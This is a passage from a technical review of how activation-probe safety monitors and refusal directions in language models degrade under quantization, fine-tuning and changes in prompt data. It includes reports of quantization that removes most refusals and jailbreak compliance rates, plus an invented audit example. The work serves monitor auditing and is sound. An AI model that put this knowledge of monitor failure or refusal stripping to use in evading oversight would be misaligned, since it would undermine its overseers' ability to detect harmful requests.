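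Some rounding methods add an offset to each group of numbers, which could translate the activations and make a monitor's old threshold unsuitable. Varshney simulated this with artificial data. A large translation left the AUC at 0.804 but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 74% to 55%, and refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When Varshney weakened the signal instead, refitting recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss. An auditor can distinguish translation from weakening by fitting a line that predicts the new model's scores from the old model's on the same prompts. Translation changes the line's intercept, and weakening lowers its slope. The simulation doesn't measure how often real quantization causes either problem.

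### Changes in refusal under 4-bit rounding

A 4-bit copy can behave differently because of its particular pattern of rounding errors. Kaya (2026) tested this in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, using three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. When Kaya began the reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. When the models wrote the whole reply to jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts before quantization and 34.8% afterwards. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

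Kaya then added random errors, of the same size as the rounding errors, to the original weights. Over six random versions, compliance changed by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points in Llama. When the real errors were halved or doubled, the change in compliance scaled nearly in proportion, and reversing their sign reversed the direction of the estimated change. Neither reversed model differed significantly from its original, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy. The result is less clear for Llama, where three versions with shuffled rounding errors averaged about half the real change. Treating rounding as random noise may predict roughly how far a direction turns, but it doesn't predict the change in behaviour.

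Kaya also measured how far the activations moved along the original model's refusal direction. A lower projection onto this direction should mean the model is less likely to refuse. The table shows the average change on each setting's prompts, in units that are not comparable between the two models.

| Model and rounding | Setting | Change in projection | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard 4-bit | Reply started for the model | −0.80 | +6.2 points |
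| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 (another 4-bit format) | Reply started for the model | −0.61 | −0.7, not significant |
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard 4-bit | Jailbreak prompt | −1.42 | −2.3, not significant |
| Llama-3.2-3B, standard 4-bit | Jailbreak prompt | +0.13 | −10.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, standard 4-bit | Reply started for the model | +0.11 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, errors doubled | Jailbreak prompt | −0.33 | Largest fall of any Llama version |

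Qwen2.5-3B's projection fell furthest on the jailbreak prompts, where its compliance hardly changed. Doubling Llama's rounding errors reduced its compliance the most, but moved its projection in the direction expected for less refusal. The correlation between projection and compliance was negative in both models, as expected, at −0.44 across all 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B and −0.54 across all 14 versions of Llama. Only Llama's correlation was significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.047).

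These projections are scores from a frozen direction, not cosines between the old direction and a new one. They cover only the harmful and jailbreak prompts, so they can't distinguish a uniform shift of all prompts from a change in the separation between classes. The 4-bit Llama also refused harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks 5.7 percentage points more often. A general shift towards refusing such prompts would explain both changes better than improved recognition of harm.

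### Rounding the key-value cache

Rounding the key-value cache can eliminate most of a chat model's refusals, even when the weights stay at full precision. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and counted how many of each model's refusals turned into compliance. With the whole cache at 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits.

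Qwen's collapse extended beyond refusal. Even at 6 bits, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about 1,800-fold. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, so a check of its general performance would probably have missed the lost refusals.

Xu and colleagues also rounded the cache to 3 bits in one layer at a time. In Qwen, rounding the first layer alone removed 68.8% of refusals. In Mistral, rounding the most sensitive layer removed 34.2%, and 12 of the 32 layers each caused a loss of more than 10%. In Gemma, no single layer caused a loss of more than 5.4%.

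The damage depends partly on how the software sets the size of its rounding steps. In these single-layer tests, all coordinates in a layer shared one step size, set by the coordinate with the widest range. If that range is 100, 3-bit rounding divides it into seven steps of about 14. A coordinate with a range of 5 then rounds to the same value for nearly every input, and its information is lost. With its own step size of 0.7, it would keep most of that information. Giving each coordinate its own step size at the most sensitive layer prevented 54.5% of the refusal loss in Qwen, 76.9% in Mistral and all of it in Gemma.

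Xu and colleagues then found that the rounding error at the most sensitive layer projected 8.2 times as strongly onto the refusal direction in a model where separate steps helped little as in one where they helped a lot. This measures the size of an error, not how far the direction turned. An error along the refusal direction can shift both classes or bring them closer together, but it can't turn that direction by itself. Agreement with the original direction could therefore stay high in a badly damaged model.

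An auditor could also miss the problem by reading activations only at the end of the prompt. Xu and colleagues rounded keys and values before attention used them, so the rounding affected the prompt's own activations. If a serving system instead processes the prompt at full precision and rounds only the stored copies of the keys and values, the prompt's activations don't change. The new direction will then have a cosine of 1 with the reference, even if rounding changes the model's behaviour once it starts to reply.

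Storing the cache at 8 bits can still remove refusals. In the serving program vLLM, an 8-bit floating-point format removed 30.3% of Qwen's refusals because it covers a wide range of values at low precision. A more precise 8-bit format removed 7.1%, and evenly spaced 8-bit rounding in a simulation removed 0.2%. Keeping only Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced the share of refusals lost at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%.

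### Where the reference direction holds

Rounding weights to 8 bits turned the reference direction by no more than 9° in all seven models tested. In five models with weights known to be rounded to 4 bits, it turned by 8° to 19°. These models have at most 9 billion parameters, and the directions cover only sentiment, length of reasoning and refusal. If the classes are equally spread in every direction, a frozen probe keeps about 95% of its separation after a 19° turn. This fits the results of Duan's benchmark, where quantization barely changed how probes rank prompts. None of the studies described here gives a cosine for 2-bit weights or a rounded key-value cache, and none set out to test activation quantization.

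Cosine doesn't measure separation, so a high cosine in a quantized model doesn't prove that the concept survived. For the concept of truth, newly fitted probes provide more direct evidence. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on statements about topics absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy in the upper layers was close to 100%, as in the original model, and stayed there when the prompt told the model to lie, even though such prompts often made the model's answers false.

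Two-bit weights did more damage to the model's answers. The original Llama model correctly judged 97% of simple affirmative statements, compared with 85% for one 2-bit copy and 68% for another. On negated statements, the second copy fell from 93% to 49%, while the first stayed at 92%. Llama-3.1-70B lost less than 1 point on affirmative statements at 2 bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine the damage at this precision either. Wrong answers also don't show whether the model has lost the distinction between true and false or has only stopped using it. Fu and colleagues did not compare the truth direction before and after quantization, and Bhandari and Wade measured cosines but did not fit new probes. Measuring cosines and fitting new probes on the same copies, from 8 bits down to 2, would show whether the cosine falls before the concept becomes harder to read.

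## Changes in the data rather than the model

A mean-difference direction can change even if the model stays the same. Most of the comparisons so far ran the same prompts through two models, but an auditor who changes the prompts between measurements will get a different direction. The difference can be much larger than the sampling error between two sets of prompts from the same source.

### What the subtraction leaves in

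To see why, write the activation on one example as

h = b + c t + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + noise.

Here b is a constant vector, c is 1 if the example has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and t is the change in the activation that the concept produces. The numbers f₁, f₂ and so on measure other features of the example, such as its length, and the vectors u₁, u₂ and so on are the changes that one unit of each feature produces. Averaging over each class and subtracting gives

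d = t + Δ₁u₁ + Δ₂u₂ + …,

where Δ₁ is the average of f₁ over the examples with the concept minus its average over the examples without it. The constant b cancels, but a feature cancels only if it has the same average in both classes. Otherwise it is a confound and adds its own vector to the direction. The vectors t and u belong to the model, while the Δs belong to the examples, so new examples can turn d in an unchanged model.

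Suppose harmfulness shifts a toy model's activations by (3, 0), and every ten extra words shift them by (0, 1). In the first dataset, harmful prompts are 40 words longer on average than harmless ones, so the mean-difference direction is (3, 4). In the second, all prompts are as short as the first dataset's harmless ones, so the direction is (3, 0). The cosine between the two directions is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6, an angle of 53°, although both come from the same model.

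A probe built from the first dataset also performs badly on the second. If each class has a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates and the threshold is halfway between the first dataset's class means, the probe flags 99.4% of harmful prompts and 0.6% of harmless ones in the first dataset. In the second, it still flags 0.6% of harmless prompts but only 24% of harmful ones, because length no longer raises their scores. Its AUC there is 0.90, compared with 0.98 for a probe built from the second dataset. If a third dataset had harmless prompts that were 40 words longer than the harmful ones, the cosine with the first direction would be −0.28 and the old probe's AUC would be 0.16, far below chance.

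### Truth directions from different kinds of statement

Research on truth directions gives a real case of a confound that changes sign. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activation on a statement about topic i as

h = μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

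Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths g and k, the cosine between these two differences is (g² − k²)/(g² + k²). The cosine is 0 when the lengths are equal, 0.6 when t_G is twice as long as t_P, and −0.6 when t_G is half as long as t_P.

The mean difference also depends on the proportion of affirmative statements. If a share q of both the true and the false statements is affirmative, the mean difference is proportional to t_G + (2q − 1)t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equal in length, the mean difference lies 45° from t_G when all statements are affirmative, 27° when three quarters are, and 0° when half are. An auditor who added some negated statements to an old test set would therefore rotate the mean-difference direction even if the model had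 not changed.

This formula can explain a pattern in Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B's activations. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones. The formula gives the same sequence if t_P is longer than t_G at first and shorter at the end. Marks and Tegmark judged the angles from the plots and did not report cosines. They also found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter one, so agreement between datasets also depends on the model.

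One possible source of t_P is how strongly a statement's words are associated in ordinary text. Text about Paris often mentions France, so "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", even though the resulting statement is false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was +0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text without factual content did worse than chance on some datasets where this correlation was negative.

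Bürger and colleagues tested t_G and t_P in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by estimating them from all but one of six topics and applying them to the remaining topic. The AUC of t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUC of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Five other models had a similar pair of directions.

Even after Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions from the activations, a new direction could separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic therefore seems to have its own features that happen to correlate with truth. To reduce the influence of these features, Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of statements from every topic.

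Topics can also affect the mean difference through the averages μᵢ. If a topic makes up 30% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, the mean difference includes 0.2μᵢ for that topic, whether or not the model represents truth. Balancing true and false statements within each topic removes this term.

### Categories of harm and objects in street scenes

A broad concept such as harm covers many kinds of examples, and each kind can give a different direction. Maruyama and Pace computed mean-difference directions for seven categories of harmful prompts, including violence, privacy violation and financial crime, in 39 checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B. The directions stayed distinct throughout training. Those for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general harm direction, while the one for privacy stayed furthest from it. An auditor who changed the proportions of these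 categories would therefore change the general harm direction, even if the model stayed the same.

Maruyama and Pace's experiment probably makes the categories look more alike than they are. They computed all seven directions by subtracting the mean for the same harmless Alpaca prompts, so the directions share every average difference between Alpaca and the source of the harmful prompts. Much of the pattern was present at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything, so some of it must come from vocabulary or sentence structure. The study is exploratory, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected their post.

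Matched pairs remove many confounds. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) created simulated street scenes that were identical except for one visual concept. The concepts were presence, where a pedestrian or traffic barrier was there or missing, and orientation, where a pedestrian or bicycle faced left or right. They then trained linear probes on five small vision-language models, one of them in two training variants, and compared the probes' weights at the last layer.

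The probe weights for two versions of one concept were generally more similar than those for different concepts. For orientation, though, the cosine between the two versions was at most 0.20 in every model. The orientation probes could barely distinguish the orientations, so their weights were mostly arbitrary. The low cosine therefore doesn't show that the models represent the orientation of pedestrians and bicycles separately.

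InternVL3.5 gives better evidence that directions can depend on the dataset. Its pedestrian and barrel probes both worked well at short distances, but the cosine between their weights was much lower than in the other models. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that InternVL3.5 represents which object is present more than it represents that something is there. Matching the images can't remove this difference, because adding a pedestrian always adds both an object and a pedestrian. If two mean-difference directions shared a general part and each had its own object-specific part, with all three parts perpendicular and equally long, their cosine would be 0.5 even with perfect matching and unlimited data.

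These cosines compare fitted weights, not mean differences, and each probe scaled the activations by the standard deviations of its own dataset. The probes for the presence and number of pedestrians worked on real photographs in most cases, so a probe can work on new data even if its direction partly reflects its training examples.

### Probes for harmful requests on new prompts

Confounds can be especially large in safety datasets, because researchers often take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Alpaca instructions and one of two collections of harmful prompts, then tested them on other collections. The table gives the percentage of prompts the probes classified correctly for two of the seven models. Dolly contains ordinary instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful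 requests.

| Model and harmful training prompts | Held-out prompts, same sources | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Each new collection contains only one class, so these figures depend heavily on the threshold. But the results for Dolly and HarmBench together suggest that the ranking also failed. The last probe in the table flagged 5.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts and 2.5% of HarmBench's harmful ones. If the scores in both collections are Gaussian with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.41, so a new threshold would not have fixed this probe.

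To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and keep the structure. A request about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, and probes trained on AdvBench or HarmBench correctly classified 83% to 100% of the new versions as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depended on the phrasing of the harmful requests.

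The second step is weaker evidence than the first, because GPT-4o's rephrasing may have added its own style. Maruyama and Pace applied their harm directions to the same altered prompts. At the first checkpoint, the AUC for separating harmful prompts from the versions with replaced words was about 0.5 to 0.7. The AUC for separating them from the rephrased versions was again unexpectedly high early in training. Rephrasing had apparently introduced a difference that even a barely trained model's activations preserved.

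Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. These prompts contain alarming words in harmless contexts. Training on XSTest, as Tsatsos did, reduces this problem because both classes contain such words, so Δ is small for them and they contribute little to the direction.

The probes' errors came from what they had learned from their training data. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every collection, so the probes' errors don't show that the models can't recognise harm.

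### Baselines that use only the text

A classifier that sees only the words of the prompts shows how much of a probe's success the wording could explain. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words and short phrases. It classified held-out prompts from the same sources with 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. Accuracy this high means the dataset can't rule out that a probe relies on vocabulary, though it doesn't prove that the probe does.

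Comparing text classifiers that use different features helps to identify the confound. On XSTest, Tsatsos got the best text-only result from character sequences. Single words gave an average AUC of 0.68, and prompt length gave 0.51, which is close to chance. But the AUC for length ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across groups of prompts, so a confound can average out over a whole dataset and still affect a smaller test set drawn from it.

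An untrained model provides another baseline. Maruyama and Pace found that the mean-difference direction from the first checkpoint of Olmo 3 had an AUC of about 0.9 or more on prompts from the same sources as those used to compute it. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. A network with random weights has no concept of harm, but different words still produce different activations. If a direction works equally well in an untrained copy of the model, an auditor has no evidence that it measures anything the model has learned.

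### Thresholds on new data

In one of Bürger and colleagues' tests, a classifier misjudged about 200 statements about cities, all of them false statements that it classified as true. Its truth direction had an AUC of 1.0 on the same dataset. The errors occurred because the threshold had been set on other topics and the scores for cities were higher overall.

Tsatsos found a similar problem with harmful requests. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts for the four base models. Tsatsos explains that the toxic prompts scored lower than XSTest's unsafe ones.

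Part of this gap may come from overfitting. At their default threshold of zero, the same probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, so the stricter threshold must be above zero. But if zero is halfway between the classes, the probes' AUCs on held-out XSTest prompts imply that it would catch only about 80% to 86% of the unsafe ones, and catching 90% would need a threshold below zero. Tsatsos probably set the threshold using scores from the probes' training prompts, and these scores are more extreme than scores on new prompts from the same source. A threshold set on held-out XSTest prompts would have caught more of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

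The choice of harmless examples also has a large effect on AUC. With OR-Bench's toxic prompts as the positive class, the base models' probes had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84 against harmless prompts that sound harmful. Against ordinary Alpaca instructions, every probe reached at least 0.94. An auditor who replaced one set of harmless prompts with the other could mistake the difference in AUC for a large change in the model.

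### Context and prompt format

The text around a request can shift all the activations by the same vector, which affects a previously fitted threshold but not the mean-difference direction. It can also change how the concept itself affects the activations, as negation does in Bürger and colleagues' model, and this rotates the direction.

Bürger and colleagues tested truth directions estimated from simple statements on role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent answering a buyer's question about pests. Some scenarios gave the agent a reason to lie. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the replies, and Bürger sorted them into truthful and false ones. On the 104 clear cases, the truth direction t_G had an AUC of about 1.00, but the classifier built on it was right only 94% of the time. Most of its errors were lies that it classified as truthful. The new context had mainly shifted the scores, and the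 direction still separated truthful replies from false ones. A logistic-regression direction had an AUC of only 0.86 on the same replies, so how much change appears also depends on how the direction was estimated.

Small changes in format can matter when the activation comes from the last token. Marks and Tegmark read activations at the full stop after each statement. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. A mean difference cancels this effect if each country appears equally often in true and false statements. Otherwise, dropping the full stop could add a large confound.

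These tests cover single statements and short scenarios, and none tracks a direction through a long conversation. To do so, an auditor could place the same labelled requests after fixed conversations of increasing length and recompute the direction at each length. The requests, their labels and their final tokens would stay the same, so any systematic rotation of the direction would come from the earlier text.

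### Separating the two causes

Suppose an auditor computed a direction last year and computes another today with a new model and new prompts. A low cosine between the two could come from the change in model, the change in prompts or both. To separate these causes, the auditor needs four directions, one for each combination of old or new model with old or new prompts.

Comparing the models on the same data shows the effect of the model, and comparing the datasets within one model shows the effect of the data. In all four simple patterns in the table, comparing the old model on old data directly with the new model on new data gives a low cosine.

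| Old against new model, on old data | Old against new model, on new data | Old against new data, in the old model | Old against new data, in the new model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Low | Only the data changed |
| Low | Low | High | High | The model changed on both kinds of data |
| Low | High | Low | High | The model's response to a confound in the old data changed |
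| High | Low | High | Low | The model changed only on inputs like the new ones |

The third pattern shows why holding the data fixed isn't enough. In the toy model, the first dataset gave the direction (3, 4) because harmful prompts were longer. Suppose that further training removes the effect of length at this layer but leaves the effect of harmfulness at (3, 0). On the first dataset, the agreement between the old and new models falls to 0.6. On the second dataset, where the lengths match, it stays at 1. The representation of harmfulness has not changed, but an auditor with only the first dataset would attribute the drift to harmfulness instead of length.

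Probe directions from two datasets lack the shared sampling error of directions from two models tested on the same prompts, so their cosine will usually be lower even if there is no real difference between the datasets. To judge the effect of the data, the auditor should compare this cosine with the split-half agreement within each dataset.

The same design works for a frozen probe's AUC. Tsatsos's results for the distilled models include all four combinations, with one fixed layer per family.

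| Base model | Base, XSTest | Distilled, XSTest | Base, OR-Bench | Distilled, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.894 | 0.881 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.702 | 0.713 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.934 | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.825 |

In the base models, changing the data lowered the AUC by 0.09 to 0.22. Changing the model altered it by no more than 0.02 on XSTest and 0.04 on OR-Bench. An auditor who tested the old model on XSTest and the new one on OR-Bench would have seen a large drop in AUC in every model family and could easily have blamed distillation.

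Refitting the probe on the new model wouldn't have solved the problem either. Probes trained on the distilled models' activations for XSTest scored at most 0.022 higher on OR-Bench than the frozen ones. Both sets of probes were trained on the same prompts, with much the same confounds, so fixing this kind of failure requires new training examples.

### What a fixed reference set can miss

An auditor needs a fixed set of prompts because it holds every Δ constant, so any change in the direction must come from the model. But the set can only reveal changes on the kinds of input it contains. An auditor who tests only the old prompts will miss the fourth pattern in the table, where agreement is high on old data and low on new data.

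Averaging can hide a change even when the set includes the affected inputs. Suppose all harmful prompts initially differ from harmless ones by the same vector, and training turns that vector by 90° for one type of prompt that makes up 5% of the harmful examples. The new mean difference is 0.95 times the old vector plus 0.05 times a perpendicular vector of the same length, so it has turned by only 3° and the agreement is 0.999. If the affected type made up a seventh of the harmful examples, the turn would be only about 9°. If that type instead became indistinguishable from harmless prompts, the agreement would be exactly 1 at either proportion. Computing a separate direction for each type, as Maruyama and Pace did for categories of harm, would reveal these changes, although smaller groups give noisier estimates.

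An auditor can keep the fixed set and, at each check, also run a recent sample of real inputs through both the old and new models. Someone has to label that sample, because the mean difference is calculated between inputs that have the concept and inputs that don't. The auditor also has to keep the old model, because a stored reference direction isn't enough to determine how that model would have processed prompts collected later.

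## How to tell concept loss from rotation in practice

To tell a lost concept from a rotated one, an auditor keeps the test conditions fixed, estimates sampling error, checks control directions, runs the frozen probe, fits a fresh probe and intervenes on the model. To see what each step adds, suppose a company uses a probe on a chat model to detect requests for other people's personal data, then fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations. The figures for this example are invented and assume Gaussian scores.

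### Fixing the test conditions

Before running the new model, the auditor chooses the labelled prompts, layer, token position and scaling, and decides how large a loss would matter. An auditor who makes these choices afterwards can usually find a layer or scaling that supports the conclusion they expected.

The company collects 200 requests for personal data and 200 other requests with similar topics and lengths. It scales coordinates by the old model's standard deviations and decides to count a fall of more than 0.05 in a fresh probe's AUC as a loss.

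### Sampling error and control directions

Next, the auditor splits the prompts in half, keeping prompts from the same template together, and computes a direction from each half in each model. The company finds a split-half agreement of 0.90 in the old model and 0.88 in the new one. The cosine between the old model's direction from one half and the new model's direction from the other averages 0.53. Correcting for sampling error gives a cosine of 0.53/√(0.90 × 0.88) = 0.60, or an angle of 53°.

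If the corrected cosine had been near 1, the company would have found no rotation, though the concept could still have weakened or the scores shifted. Much lower split-half agreement in the new model than in the old one would have been an early sign of concept loss. If agreement had been near zero in either model, the company would have needed more prompts.

The auditor then repeats the comparison for control directions. The labels used to build them should mark real differences between the prompts, such as questions versus commands or banking versus travel. Random labels are unsuitable because the resulting direction consists only of sampling error. The company builds twelve controls, and their corrected cosines range from 0.88 to 0.96. The personal-data direction has therefore turned much further than the controls. If the controls had also been near 0.60, the turn would not have been specific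 to personal data.

### The frozen probe

The auditor measures the frozen probe's AUC and how many prompts it flags at the old threshold. If the AUC is unchanged but the flagging rate differs, that points to a translation, which a new threshold repairs. If neither has changed, the monitor still works on these prompts, regardless of the cosine. A lower AUC could come from either rotation or weakening.

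The company had set its threshold to flag 5% of ordinary requests with the old model. The table shows the results after fine-tuning, including those of two repairs.

| Model and monitor | AUC | Personal-data requests flagged | Other requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old probe | 0.95 | 75% | 5% |
| New model, old probe and threshold | 0.82 | 15% | 1% |
| New model, old probe with a new threshold | 0.82 | 36% | 5% |
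| New model, fresh probe | 0.94 | 71% | 5% |

Scores had fallen for both classes, so few requests still exceeded the old threshold. Resetting the threshold recovered some of the lost detections, but recovering most of the rest required a new probe.

### The fresh probe and a text-only baseline

The auditor fits the fresh probe on the new model's activations and tests it on held-out templates. The auditor also does this for the old model, because if the method fails there, its failure on the new model isn't evidence that the concept was lost.

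The company's fresh probe has an AUC of 0.95 in the old model and 0.94 in the new one. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.04 to +0.02, so it excludes a loss of 0.05 or more. A non-significant difference alone would be weaker evidence, because a small test can miss a large loss.

These AUCs correspond to separations of 1.29 for the frozen probe and 2.20 for the fresh one, so the frozen probe kept 59% of the available separation. The cos θ rule predicts 60% for this angle, so rotation alone can explain why the frozen probe ranks prompts less well.

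The company's text-only classifier reaches an AUC of 0.71, so the kind of wording it can use doesn't explain the fresh probe's 0.94. If the classifier had reached 0.93, the probe's score would have been little evidence that the model represents requests for personal data as such.

A probe that beats the text classifier still may not predict what the model will do. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tests whether internal measurements identify harmful text or tool use before the model produces it, or only describe the prompt and the situation so far. The paper reports negative results for all three methods it tried, on models from three families. To test a claim about future actions, an auditor needs cases in which similar prompts lead to different actions.

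If the company's fresh probe had scored 0.74 with the same cosine of 0.53, this would have indicated a real loss of the concept, because a linear probe could then have extracted little more from the activations than the wording alone provides.

### Testing whether the model uses the direction

To test whether the model still uses the concept, the auditor changes the activations and observes the output. For a direction v of length one, ablation replaces each activation h with

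h − (h·v)v.

The auditor can also add a multiple of v, to test whether more of it is enough to produce the behaviour.

In the invented case, the new model normally declines 88% of requests for personal data. It declines 31% after the company ablates the new direction, 64% after it ablates the old one and 86% after it ablates a control direction. Its answers to other requests remain coherent. The model therefore depends on the new direction, or on something that overlaps with it. Without the control and the coherence check, the company could not rule out general damage to the model as the cause of the fall.

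If ablation has no effect, the result is ambiguous, as it was for refusal in the retrained Llama model. Later layers may also rebuild the removed information, and a confound can tilt the probe direction so that ablation removes only part of the concept. In the earlier example with harmful prompts that were 40 words longer, harmfulness contributed (3, 0) to the mean difference and length contributed (0, 4), giving a unit direction of (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction from the harmfulness vector leaves (1.92, −1.44), which has length 2.4, or 80% of the original. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use harmfulness.

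The company can conclude that its concept rotated and its scores shifted, and that any loss was too small to matter. It should replace both the probe and the threshold.

### When a fresh linear probe also fails

A failed fresh probe shows only that one kind of classifier could not detect the concept at one layer and token position. The model may still represent the concept nonlinearly. Suppose examples with the concept lie at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and examples without it at (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Both class means are (0, 0), so there is no mean-difference direction, and every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. Multiplying the two coordinates separates the classes, since the product is 4 with the concept and −4 without it.

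An auditor can test for this with a quadratic probe or a small neural network. But a flexible probe may compute the concept from words that the activations preserve, even if the model does not. The probe's result therefore needs a separate baseline, such as an equally flexible classifier that uses only the text.

The concept may also be readable at another layer. Duan found that large losses in frozen probes were concentrated in particular combinations of concept and layer, so testing only one layer could give an unusually good or bad result.

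Token position also matters. In 12 of Duan's comparisons, frozen probes lost 0.082 AUC on the model's response and 0.030 on the prompt. A concept that a probe can't read at the end of the prompt may become readable once the model starts to answer.

Searching many layers and tokens can make a useless probe look successful by chance. With 100 test examples per class, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.04, so the best of 30 independent useless probes would score about 0.58 on average. The auditor should choose the best layer and token on one set of prompts and report the AUC for that choice on another. If every test fails, the auditor can conclude that the tested probes could not detect the concept at the tested layers and tokens.

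### How often routine updates break frozen probes

The largest test of frozen probes described here is Duan's benchmark, which covers Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained logistic probes to detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The last probe, which Duan calls the refusal-compliance monitor, used XSTest. The probes read the final prompt token at six layers, with five training samples each.

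The updates included several kinds of quantization and three kinds of fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. Duan also merged each adapter into the model's weights, and trained adapters on a 4-bit model, a method called QLoRA. A large drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is a final AUC below 0.70.

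| Update | Results | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

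Overall, 1.9% of the quantization results were large drops. Duan's benchmark also covers quantized activations, but it measures probe performance, not the cosine between directions.

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning remained large when the cut-off for a large drop varied from 0.03 to 0.07. The rate of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. However, the evidence is more limited than the total of 2,520 results implies, because many of them aren't independent. The 1,680 fine-tuning results come from only eight trained adapters, since the merged models reuse the LoRA adapters, and neighbouring layers of the same model don't give independent results.

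Duan concludes that adapting a quantized model is riskier than quantizing it, since NF4 alone did little damage. But differences in training data may explain part of the higher rate for QLoRA than for LoRA. The QLoRA adapters were trained only on safety data, while the LoRA adapters also covered general instructions and privacy, and harmfulness probes lost much more after safety training than after privacy training.

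The frequency of large drops also varied by concept, from 57% of results for personal information to 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. This ranking is partly a result of measuring loss by AUC. The refusal-compliance probe started with a median AUC of 0.993 and would have to lose about 35% of its separation for its AUC to fall by 0.05. The personal-information probe started at 0.848 and would have to lose only 19% for the same fall. In terms of separation, the median loss was about 31% for personal information, 12% each for harmfulness and high-stakes situations, and 8% for refusal-compliance. Personal information is still the most fragile concept by this measure, but the gap between harmfulness and high-stakes situations disappears.

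AUC can also change little when detection at a strict threshold gets much worse. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the high-stakes probe's median detection rate fell by 12 percentage points, although its median AUC fell by only 0.014.

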